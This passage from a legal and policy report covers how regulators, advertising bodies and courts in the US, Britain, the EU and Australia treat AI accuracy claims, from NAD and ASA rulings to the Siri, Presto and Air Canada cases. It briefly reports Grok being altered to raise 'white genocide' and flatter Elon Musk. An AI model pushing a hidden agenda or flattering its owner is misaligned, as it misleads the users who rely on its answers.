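The most common objection in these comments is constitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The ACLU argues that a developer makes the same kind of choice when it decides what its chatbot may say and which sources it should use. Fentonmiller likewise argues in Techdirt that the Supreme Court regards what the FTC calls "steering" as editing.

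The FTC faced a similar question in 2004, when it declined to act against Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news coverage itself. Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, says the agency cannot regulate bias in AI services, just as it cannot regulate bias in encyclopedias or cable news. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say a future commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines.

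The ACLU does not extend this protection to AI tools that rank job applicants or screen tenants. It treats their use as conduct, so states may regulate discrimination involving these tools like any other discrimination. If that is right, the FTC's example is awkward, because Colorado's law covers decision tools and the free speech problem mainly concerns chatbots.

The constitutional argument also has limits. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training an AI model is expression, and Sayyed notes that Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question in *Moody*. The First Amendment also does not protect false factual claims in advertising. Even the digital rights groups accept that deception law may apply to a company that describes its product one way and secretly designs it another way.

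Much depends on the remedy. An order to stop using a misleading slogan is routine, but one making a company describe its own values as "ideological" would force it to take the government's side in a political argument. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that requiring developers to publish their system prompts might be constitutional, because the text already exists and its content is a matter of fact. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants wanted at least some transparency of this kind. Publishing the prompts would reveal the instruction in the tax example, but not a preference the developer had trained into the model.

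### The theory without the politics

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives a broader reason for concern in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It observes that people now use AI for financial, legal and medical questions, so the integrity of these systems "becomes a consumer protection issue". That would be true whatever a developer's leanings.

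The FTC's theory looks much stronger in a commercial case. Suppose a shopping assistant promises to find "the best vacuum cleaner for your needs" but secretly ranks vacuum cleaners by the commission their makers pay. The promise is fairly specific, the hidden goal is documented, and most buyers would care about it. The FTC would not need to decide which vacuum cleaner was best, or rely on a promise supposedly made by the whole industry. The third, fourth and fifth steps of its argument all hold.

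Sayyed proposes that the FTC pursue only claims it can verify, such as that a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. The agency would not challenge the quality or viewpoint of advice about a marriage, where many answers are defensible.

Grok is a harder case. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite updates after which it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, or gave unrealistic praise to Elon Musk, the head of xAI. They see the FTC's failure to investigate as a sign of political bias. If xAI made such changes deliberately while selling Grok as "truth-seeking", the FTC would have a better example of undisclosed steering than any in its proposal. The FTC would still have to prove intent and show that buyers took the slogan seriously, but it could investigate under Section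 5 as it stands.

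## Advertising self-regulation, and consumer law in Britain, Europe and Australia

Like the FTC, the National Advertising Division (NAD) asks American companies to prove their accuracy claims. The advertising industry set up NAD in 1971 to review national advertising, and NAD opened its first inquiries involving AI in 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). NAD has no legal powers, so it relies on companies' cooperation and on the threat of referring them to the FTC.

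### How the National Advertising Division works

Any company, consumer or nongovernmental organization can file a challenge with NAD. NAD also starts 20 to 25 percent of its cases itself, according to BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs it. Competitors pay to file. *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) lists fees for a standard case ranging from $10,000 for a company with revenue under $250 million to $48,000 for one with $5 billion or more. BBB National Programs' partners get a discount.

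In National Advertising Division (NAD) cases, the advertiser has the burden of proof. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls NAD a favorable forum for challengers because they don't have to prove a rival's claim false, which they would generally have to do in court. NAD applies the same "reasonable basis" test as the FTC. An advertiser can keep confidential test data from its challenger, but it must provide a summary of the method and results.

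In a standard NAD case, the advertiser has 15 business days to send its evidence. The challenger then has 10 to reply, and the advertiser another 10 to respond. NAD holds any meetings within the next 15 and decides within 20 business days of the last meeting. If everyone uses all the available time, the case takes 70 business days, or about 14 weeks. NAD can decide simple disputes in 20 business days, but that track excludes complex evidence, so it would rarely suit a dispute over an accuracy test.

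If the evidence is too weak, NAD recommends that the company change or drop the claim. The recommendation is not a finding that the company broke the law. The company can agree to comply or appeal to the National Advertising Review Board. On appeal, a panel of three advertisers, one advertising agency member and one member of the public considers the evidence afresh. If the company refuses to comply, NAD refers the case to the FTC or another government agency and may report the advertisement to the platform that carried it.

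NAD also refers companies to the FTC when they ignore it. In September 2026 it announced that it would refer Genspark, which had advertised its AI agents on its website and in the New York City subway. The company gave no substantive response despite numerous attempts to reach it, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Genspark to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). BBB National Programs says that the FTC gives such referrals priority, but the FTC decides for itself whether to bring a case.

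### Apple Intelligence and Microsoft Copilot

NAD's 2025 decisions on Apple and Microsoft were not about accuracy, but they show how it treats footnotes and user surveys.

Apple advertised Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, as "Available Now". In *Apple Intelligence* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) considered product demonstrations, support pages and press releases. These showed that the features worked, but that Apple had released them in stages after the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024. Image generation and the link to ChatGPT arrived in December, and prioritized notifications the following March. Apple had not yet released the promised improvements to Siri, its voice assistant, by the time NAD decided the case in April 2025.

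A footnote led to small print saying that some features would come later. NAD found this disclosure inadequate because it was hard to notice and contradicted the main claim. It accepted Apple's revised page, which stated in bold under each Siri feature that the feature was still in development. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations. It also permanently withdrew a commercial demonstrating the new Siri. Buyers also sued over the new Siri's delay.

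Microsoft advertised Copilot, the AI assistant for its office software, with the claim that "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive" after successively longer periods of use. The claim was based on a survey of 885 business users, whose answers matched the advertised percentages. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) still recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis, because the survey measured perceived rather than actual productivity. In NAD's view, the claim implied an objective result even with the word "say".

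This is a strict reading of a sentence that accurately reported the survey, and a buyer could reasonably be expected to notice the word "say". NAD's reasoning is more persuasive for claims about accuracy. If a company advertised that "90 percent of users say our answers are correct", the survey would miss every error that users did not notice.

Microsoft's advertisements did not mention that Copilot could summarize documents of only up to 80,000 words and rewrite passages of only up to 3,000. NAD did not ask Microsoft to disclose these limits, because internal records showed that users rarely reached them. It did ask Microsoft to disclose more clearly that Copilot's chat tool produced only text, which users had to paste into Word or PowerPoint themselves. Microsoft withdrew several figures during the inquiry, including "Writing a first draft 43% faster", so NAD did not rule on them.

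### Decisions on accuracy

Since then, NAD has ruled on test results for two baby products and a system that detects falls.

Horizon Brands advertised a baby monitor with "Laugh Detection" and "Cry Detection" but gave no accuracy figure. BBB National Programs (2025) reports that the company's internal tests showed about 89 percent accuracy for laughing and 78 percent for crying. NAD found the testing too limited to support the claims. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims*, a law firm's commentary, adds that NAD mentioned a small sample. The detection worked only if the baby was in the frame and a certain distance from the camera. NAD recommended that Horizon Brands disclose these limits prominently and told it to stop saying the monitor could "ensure" a baby's safety.

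If the 78 percent is recall, the monitor missed more than one in five crying babies. Most parents would probably expect better from a product sold for "cry detection", even if its advertising gave no accuracy figure.

Dorel, which sells smart bassinets, claimed that its AI could "translate your little one's cries" and tell parents whether a baby "might be" sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry. NAD found this claim supported in March 2026. According to BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel's AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026), the company submitted peer-reviewed research on the model and evidence of its performance in the bassinets. The lawyer Mon (2026) reports in *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims* that the AI distinguished types of cries with about 92 percent accuracy and remained as accurate after Dorel built it into the product.

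NAD's test, which Mon also quotes, covers the data used to train the model, the model's performance on new data, and whether it works in the product being sold. Dorel had bought its AI from a Swiss company, much as Workado had taken its model from two students, but Dorel could show how the AI performed in its own product. The 92 percent figure is still open to doubt because babies can't confirm why they were crying, so it depends on how accurately people labeled the test recordings.

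SafelyYou, which sells camera systems that detect falls in homes for older people, advertised that "Falls are detected with over 99% accuracy". In August 2026 NAD found that the evidence supported the figure but recommended that the company disclose its basis, including that it came from a single study (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported*, 2026). A buyer who saw this disclosure could ask whose falls the study covered. The FTC's order against Workado doesn't require a disclosure of this kind.

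NAD also accepted the claim of "only one false alarm per sensor every two years". That rate is more useful to a care home than the accuracy figure, because a home with 100 sensors can work out that it should expect about one false alarm a week.

NAD found less support for SafelyYou's broader claims. The company had data on more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, but acknowledged in its own report that the data did not establish causation. Caregivers had used the system's information to change residents' care, and Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that the studies did not separate the AI's effect from that of those changes. NAD therefore objected to "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". It also recommended dropping "industry-leading", because SafelyYou had no reliable comparison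 with competitors.

Yet NAD accepted that the system was "proven to reduce falls by 40%" in the communities SafelyYou serves. Kilpatrick attributes this to the narrower wording. But limiting a claim to existing customers doesn't show that the product caused the improvement, so the two conclusions are hard to reconcile.

Kami Vision, another seller of fall detectors, had claimed that its camera "ensures 99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts", and elsewhere put the figure at 99.5 percent. According to Kelley Drye's *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims*, the company permanently dropped the claims after the inquiry began, so NAD did not assess them. Even if the 99 percent figure was right, the claim of "no more false alerts" was doubtful. Falls are rare, so a camera with that accuracy could still give many false alerts, like the essay detector that mostly flagged students' own work.

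Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* found in February 2026 that NAD had started all its AI cases itself, without a complaint from a competitor. NAD opened the SafelyYou inquiry the same way. The fees may discourage small companies from complaining. Competitors whose own accuracy figures are poorly tested also have a reason not to complain, since Venable warns that challengers may be challenged in return.

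### Britain's Advertising Standards Authority

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the British advertising industry's independent regulator, also puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. Under rule 3.7 of its code for non-broadcast advertising, a company must hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before it publishes the advertisement. If the evidence is inadequate, the ASA can treat the claim as misleading without testing the product.

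In October 2023, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against the app developer Codeway. An Instagram advertisement showed a very blurry picture beside a sharp one, with the caption "Enhance your Photos with AI". According to HSF Kramer's *AI washing*, the ASA decided that consumers would take the pictures as an objective claim about what the app could do. As there was no evidence that users could get such results, the advertisement exaggerated the app's performance.

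The Codeway ruling concerned the quality of an image. The ASA has also ruled against an AI product advertised with unauthorized medical claims, and against AI chat apps whose advertisements objectified women. It did not test an accuracy figure in any of these rulings.

The ASA's advice article *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* gives the example of an assistant that calculates a meal's nutritional content from a photograph. If the advertiser had no evidence of the AI's accuracy, the advertisement could be misleading, or irresponsible if it led people to eat badly. The article also suggests that the ASA may treat vague promises of "productivity" as puffery, though Microsoft's percentages would probably have been too specific to qualify.

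Sellers also can't shift the blame to the model's developer. The ASA's *AI as a marketing term* says companies remain responsible for misleading claims even if they don't understand the technology or know how to test it. A retailer that puts its own brand on another company's chatbot therefore needs to get the developer's test results or run its own tests.

The ASA looks for problems as well as responding to complaints. Its *'AI' as a Marketing Term* (2024) describes a monitoring system that collects more than 3 million advertisements a month. The system found about 16,000 different AI-related advertisements between July and September 2024. Of these, 68 percent promoted products for businesses, and the code covers such advertisements too.

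The ASA cannot impose fines. Its usual remedy is to rule that an advertisement must not appear again in the same form, as it did with an advertisement for a robot dog in a case described by the law firm Wiggin. If a company persists, the ASA can ask online platforms to remove the company's advertisements, or it can refer the company to Trading Standards, the local authorities that enforce consumer law.

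### The power to fine in Britain

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government agency, can impose much heavier penalties. Before April 2025 it had to persuade a court that a company had broken consumer law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can now decide this itself, order the company to change its conduct and fine it up to £300,000 or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company can appeal to a court.

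In Britain, a company with a turnover of £50 million could be fined up to £5 million the first time it advertises a false accuracy rate. The FTC has few ways to obtain money from such a company for a first violation.

The CMA has to prove that the company broke the law, which is a heavier burden than the ASA's. The CMA's fining power is limited to consumer protection, so it does not cover most of the AI advertisements the ASA counted. The CMA opened its first investigations under the new power in November 2025, and they concerned online pricing and sales tactics.

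### Europe and Australia

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a false accuracy claim as a misleading action if it is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying the product. Article 6 covers false or deceptive information about a product's main characteristics, including the results to expect from using it and the results of tests on it. A seller could break the rule by inventing an accuracy figure or by misdescribing a real test. As in the United States, a factually correct statement can still be deceptive because of how the seller presents it.

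Article 12 allows courts and authorities to require a company to prove a factual claim, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient. Unlike American law, it does not require the company to have had its evidence when it published the advertisement. A sound test done afterwards could therefore help a company more in Europe than in the United States, although national rules and courts may be stricter.

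National authorities enforce the directive. Italy's authority, for example, investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek over its warnings about hallucinations. Penalties vary by country, but for widespread violations that several countries pursue together, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the company's annual turnover in those countries. The directive protects only consumers, so business customers must rely on a separate directive on misleading advertising. The EU AI Act has its own rules on disclosing accuracy.

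Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in trade generally, so it can protect business buyers as well as consumers. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can send a company a notice demanding material that could support its claims. But to obtain a penalty, it usually has to prove in court that the claim was false or misleading. In 2022 Australia raised the maximum penalty for a company to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if a court can't determine the benefit, 30 percent of turnover during the violation.

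The ACCC's case against the hotel comparison site Trivago shows how Australian consumer law could apply to an AI product, although Trivago did not market its site as AI. Trivago told consumers it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid it. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. The ACCC sued in 2018, and in 2022 the Federal Court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC's 2025 lawsuit against Microsoft involves AI but concerns whether Microsoft hid a cheaper subscription without Copilot, not how accurate Copilot is.

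The routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who has to prove what | Speed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD (United States) | The advertiser must support its claim | Up to about 14 weeks in a standard case, before any appeal or extension | Recommendation, then referral to an agency |
| ASA (Britain) | The advertiser must support its claim | Varies with the complexity of the case | Ban on repeating the advertisement |
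| CMA (Britain) | The CMA must establish a violation | No fixed deadline | Fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover |
| National authorities (EU) | The authority can demand proof and treat an unproven claim as inaccurate | Varies by country | Orders and fines set by national law |
| ACCC (Australia) | The ACCC must usually prove its case in court | Over three years for Trivago | Court penalties, which can exceed A$50 million |

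A company that wants a competitor to stop advertising an untested "99 percent" accuracy figure will probably do better to go to NAD or the ASA, because the competitor then has to produce its test. Neither body can make the competitor give up what it earned from the claim, so a seller that expects a short sales campaign may lose little by waiting for the decision and then complying.

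## Lawsuits by buyers, competitors and investors

Buyers, competitors and investors can also sue a company that overstates how accurate its AI product is. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, so these plaintiffs rely on state consumer laws, the Lanham Act and securities laws. They often have to prove things that the FTC doesn't.

The most important difference is that the FTC can win by showing that a company had no evidence for its claim, while a private plaintiff usually can't. A California appeals court explained in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003) that state officials can demand an advertiser's evidence, but private plaintiffs must bring their own. A Workado customer suing in California would therefore need evidence that the company's detector was less than 98 percent accurate, as showing that Workado had no proof of that figure would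 not be enough.

| Who sues | What they must show about the claim | Whether the company's state of mind matters | What harm they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | It matters to buyers and is likely to mislead them, or the company lacked evidence for it | No | None |
| Buyers | It was false or misleading | Usually not | Usually that they relied on it and lost money |
| Competitors | It was a false or misleading statement of fact that matters to buyers | No | Lost sales or a damaged reputation |
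| Investors suing for fraud | It was a material misstatement or omission | Yes, the company must have known or been reckless | That they relied on it and lost money because of it |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | It was a material misstatement or omission | Depends on the charge | None |

### What buyers have to prove

Reliance means the claim influenced the purchase. The rules vary by state. New York, for example, doesn't require reliance and lets a buyer claim at least $50 for a deceptive practice or $500 for a false advertisement.

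A buyer may have overpaid for a product even if it works. Lawyers call the excess the price premium. Suppose a text detector sells for $49 a month when buyers think it is right 98 percent of the time, but would sell for $30 if they knew it was right 75 percent of the time. Each subscriber has overpaid by $19 a month, whether or not the detector ever gave that person a wrong answer. Thousands of buyers can then more easily sue together in a class action, because nobody has to trace the detector's mistakes for each customer.

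### The class action over Siri

Buyers sued Apple for advertising an improved Siri that was not yet available. Apple told customers in March 2025 that the new features would come later, and the first buyer sued that month. Seven related suits followed. According to Clarkson, Danitz and King's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a filing by the buyers' lawyers, the combined complaint named 69 plaintiffs and relied on the consumer laws of nearly every state. The buyers alleged that Apple had shown the new Siri at work in presentations, commercials and viral videos although the features did not exist. The dispute was about availability, but buyers suing over accuracy would face many of the same problems of proof.

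Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the buyers had not properly explained how they relied on its marketing, and that it had said from the start that the features would arrive over time. It also argued that it had delivered more than 20 other AI features and that people buy new iPhones for many reasons. Apple said the buyers would no longer have any loss once it delivered the missing features for free.

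The buyers' survey expert measured the loss with conjoint analysis, in which researchers ask people to choose between products with different features and prices, then estimate each feature's value from their choices. The expert concluded that the promised Siri features had added 5.5 percent to the price. The phones cost about $1,110 on average, so each buyer would have overpaid by about $61, for a total of $2.26 billion across roughly 37 million phones.

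In December 2025, before the court had ruled on Apple's request, the two sides agreed in principle to settle. Apple is to pay $250 million, about 11 percent of the maximum damages. It denies any wrongdoing, according to the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy. Buyers can claim $25 per phone if they expected one of the new Siri features and didn't receive it. The payment could fall, or rise to as much as $95, depending on how many people claim.

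Five of the named plaintiffs opposed the deal. Truth in Advertising's *Worst False Ad Settlements of 2026* (2026) reports that they argued some people had paid over $1,000 specifically for the new Siri and deserved to return the phone or receive something closer to their actual loss. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Noël Wise rejected their proposal to divide the buyers into groups because the features were worth the same on every eligible phone. Her reasoning fits the price premium theory, under which everybody paid the same inflated price, but it doesn't help a buyer who would otherwise have bought a much cheaper phone.

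The July order expressly does not decide whether Apple did anything wrong. Buyers have until December 21, 2026, to file a claim or an objection. Truth in Advertising lists the final hearing for February 24, about seven months before the hearing date in the order.

### How courts treat demonstrations and figures

Apple settled, so no court has decided whether its Siri advertisements were misleading. Clarkson, Danitz and King told the judge that there were few trial court opinions on AI products and almost no appellate ones. They had a reason to stress the uncertainty, since they were defending a settlement worth a fraction of the possible damages.

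An older Siri case, *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*, did concern accuracy. Buyers of the iPhone 4S, the first phone with Siri, complained that it often misunderstood questions or gave wrong answers, unlike in Apple's commercials. A federal court in California dismissed the suit in 2014, reasoning that Apple had never promised Siri would work every time and that viewers wouldn't expect a commercial to show failed attempts.

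The iPhone buyers would have had a stronger case if Apple had advertised a figure. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a federal appeals court dismissed "Less is More" in advertisements for slow-growing grass as puffery but treated "50% Less Mowing" as a specific, measurable claim. Even with a figure, the iPhone buyers would still have had to show that the true rate was lower.

Courts may also be less forgiving of a demonstration when the product costs more and its errors do more harm. A phone buyer expects Siri to mishear a song title now and then, but a hospital that sees a flawless demonstration of a transcription tool may reasonably expect it not to invent a drug dose. The hospital's lawyers would still prefer to have the seller's error rate in writing.

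### What competitors have to prove

A competitor suing under the Lanham Act mainly has to prove that the seller's statement is false. If it is literally false, courts generally presume that it deceived buyers. If it is only misleading, the competitor usually needs a survey showing how buyers understood it. A competitor could challenge "detects 98 percent of AI-written texts" with a good test, but would probably also need a survey to challenge "hallucination-free", because the seller could reply that the phrase means only that the cited cases exist.

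*Southland Sod* also made it easier for competitors to challenge advertisements that cite tests. A competitor can win by showing that the tests don't support the claim, even without better test results of its own. This is the closest a private suit comes to the FTC's approach, since the dispute is about the quality of the seller's evidence. If Workado had advertised that "tests prove" its detector is 98 percent accurate, a competitor could have pointed out that the tests used research abstracts.

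A competitor may have more trouble proving its own loss. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer" advertising in 2023. A federal court dismissed the case that November because the firm had not shown that it had lost any clients or income. The FTC, which announced a settlement with DoNotPay in 2024, did not have to show that any lawyer had lost work.

In a market with only two sellers, a court can reasonably infer that one company's false claim took sales from the other. That inference is harder with chatbots and writing tools, because customers have dozens of similar options. A small competitor may be losing sales to several exaggerated claims at once and be unable to tell which one drew away a particular customer.

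### What investors have to prove

Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. They generally have to set out facts that strongly suggest this before they can obtain the company's internal documents. Investors can prove reliance more easily than buyers can. If a company's shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflects its public statements, so an investor need not have read them.

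Most investor cases about AI have concerned whether the company used AI at all or had the technology it described. In the earliest SEC cases of this kind, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI it claimed to use for picking investments, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Investors in the health company formerly known as Sema4 settled a similar complaint, about an AI data platform they said did not exist, for $4.8 million, according to Law360's *Health Data Co. Inks $4.8M Settlement To End Investor Suit*.

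### Presto's 95 percent

The SEC case most closely related to accuracy claims concerned Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice assistant for taking drive-through orders. In November 2021 Presto advertised "over 94% accuracy even in noisy environments". It later told investors that over 95 percent of orders needed no intervention. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), that figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Presto also used workers in places such as the Philippines and India to enter orders. They entered every order taken with the first version of Presto's own software, and about 70 percent of those taken with a more advanced version that it began testing in June 2023.

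An accuracy figure can be true of a service and still mislead people about the AI. The SEC objected that Presto had not made clear that the technology behind its 94 percent figure belonged to another company, but it did not find that the figure was wrong. Presto's own system may also have been quite accurate, since one executive wrote that it could reach "95% or more with humans". But investors were putting money into software that could replace order-takers. If Presto has to pay somebody to type in each order, it will earn much less from every restaurant it adds.

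In January 2023, a Presto executive objected that the company was citing 95 percent accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". In December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed that its own technology's non-intervention rate averaged 85 percent, even counting only interventions by restaurant staff.

Despite these messages, the SEC based its main charge on a provision that requires only negligence. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty. The SEC took into account Presto's poor finances, its cooperation and the corrections it had made.

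### The charges over Nate

Three months later, the founder of the shopping app Nate faced much more serious charges over similar facts. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), Saniger raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases in the app without human involvement. Holland & Knight reports that Saniger allegedly claimed automation rates above 90 percent when the real rate was "essentially zero". Workers in the Philippines and Romania handled the orders, according to Morris (2025).

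The SEC makes one allegation about accuracy, that Nate successfully completed a smaller share of transactions than Saniger had told investors. This is minor compared with the allegation that the app's AI could not complete purchases at all.

The Justice Department also charged Saniger with two counts of fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. According to SC Media, prosecutors said Saniger had told employees to keep the automation rate secret and had restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. If they can prove this, he would find it difficult to argue that he made an honest mistake. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* contrasts the charges with an earlier SEC settlement on similar facts, which was based on negligence and included no fine. That description matches the Presto case. The law firm attributes the change to the Justice Department's growing confidence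 in bringing criminal cases about AI, but the alleged secrecy could also explain much of the difference.

### Shareholder suits against Evolv and Apple

Evolv's shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had overstated how well its scanners detected weapons and had wrongly recorded millions in revenue from unpaid trials, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to settle. A court gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and scheduled the final hearing for September, according to Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) puts the payment at about 9 percent of the estimated maximum damages.

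The settlement also covers the accounting allegations, so the allegations about accuracy alone might have settled for much less. The investors still did better financially than the schools that had bought the scanners, because the FTC's order let some schools cancel their contracts but gave them no refunds. Evolv Technologies (2026) disclosed in August that a court had also preliminarily approved a second settlement, of claims that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf.

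The Siri delay also led to a shareholder suit. Fortune (2026) reports that South Korea's National Pension Service leads the case, which alleges billions of dollars in stock market losses. Apple argues that nothing proves it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to 9to5Mac. This argument could defeat the investors, but it would be weak against the buyers, because most consumer laws don't require them to prove what Apple knew. Apple asked the court to dismiss the suit in February 2026, and both sides have since finished their written arguments, according to Kessler Topaz.

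### Why buyers seldom sue over accuracy

Apple announced the Siri delay, so buyers knew what was missing. A customer of an inaccurate detector sees only that it flagged some texts and cleared others. To find out that a 98 percent claim is false, the customer would need enough texts of known origin to rule out bad luck. Unlike the FTC, buyers generally can't see the company's test records until after they sue, but their complaint must already explain what was false and why.

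The FTC published the 74.5 percent figure in its complaint against Workado, which would have given a customer's lawyer a good starting point. But few buyers of ordinary AI tools will have an FTC complaint to draw on.

Small losses are another obstacle. By May 2026, the lawyers in the Siri case had worked more than 12,700 hours, worth about $11.9 million at their usual rates, and had spent about $350,000 on expenses. They could take that risk because the case covered 37 million phones. A Workado subscriber paid at most $588. If 1,000 people had subscribed for a full year and each had overpaid by $19 a month, as in the earlier example, their combined loss would be $228,000, which is less than the Siri lawyers' expenses.

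Many companies' terms of service also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration, one customer at a time. The Supreme Court allowed such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), it enforced a ban on class proceedings even though proving one claim would have cost more than the claim was worth. Customers who dispute a product's advertised accuracy often face this problem, because an expert charges about as much to test the product for one customer as for a million.

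Arbitration clauses don't bind government agencies, or competitors and investors who never accepted the terms. For customers who did accept them, lawyers can file thousands of individual arbitrations at once, which may leave the company owing large filing fees. But the lawyers need to find thousands of customers who know they have a complaint, and few users of an inaccurate product may know that they do.

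### Do class actions deter false claims?

Critics say class actions produce large fees for lawyers and little for anyone else. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, named the Siri settlement one of the year's worst. The lawyers have requested $62.5 million, a quarter of the fund and about five times the value of the hours they had reported by May. Many buyers will probably get nothing because they won't file a claim. Clarkson, Danitz and King list four comparable settlements over phones and watches. In three of them, 2.6 to 3.6 percent of the people covered filed claims, and in the fourth 18 percent did.

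If the court grants the fees and the other expected costs, about $181 million will be left for buyers. That is enough to pay $25 each for a fifth of the phones. If buyers claim for fewer than about 5 percent of the phones, the payments will reach the $95 cap with money left over. Judge Wise thought this unlikely because of the extensive plans for notifying buyers, although three of the four comparable settlements had claim rates that low. None of the money can go back to Apple. If paying more to buyers isn't practical, the leftover money will go to another court-approved recipient.

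Deterrence depends on how much the company pays, regardless of who receives it. Apple's $250 million settlement is over 100 times what DoNotPay, accessiBe and the "Active Listening" firms together agreed to pay the FTC, but it is 0.6 percent of what buyers spent on the phones. If the buyers' experts are right that the Siri advertising added $2.26 billion to what buyers paid, Apple would still be about $2 billion better off after the settlement. The experts' estimate assumes that the advertised features never arrive, so the amount may be much smaller if they were only delayed.

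## Who is responsible when an AI product states something false

An AI product can give a false answer that costs someone money or damages a reputation. A court may have to decide whether the loss falls on the developer that built the system, the deployer that offered it to customers, or the user who believed the answer. A company's statements about reliability can affect that decision, because promises make it more reasonable to rely on the answer and disclaimers make it less so.

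### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months asking for the money. An Air Canada employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

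Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The duty of care followed from the relationship between a company and its customer.

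Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

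The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate and should not have to check one part against another.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

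Air Canada was liable because it had offered the chatbot to customers as a source of information, whether or not it had advertised the chatbot as accurate. But the test was negligence, so a company in its position could try to defend itself with the kind of evidence that supports an accuracy claim. If Air Canada had tested the chatbot on questions about refunds and corrected the errors it found, Rivers would have had to consider whether that was reasonable care. The decision records no such evidence.

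Many discussions of AI liability cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but it is a weak precedent. In an email discussion among legal scholars, Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. In the same discussion, Low (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) wondered whether the contract terms Air Canada relied on would have held up against a consumer. Nobody knows, because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them. The decision also doesn't mention any warning on the chatbot that its answers might be wrong.

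### Why warnings helped OpenAI

OpenAI's warnings were important to its defense in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

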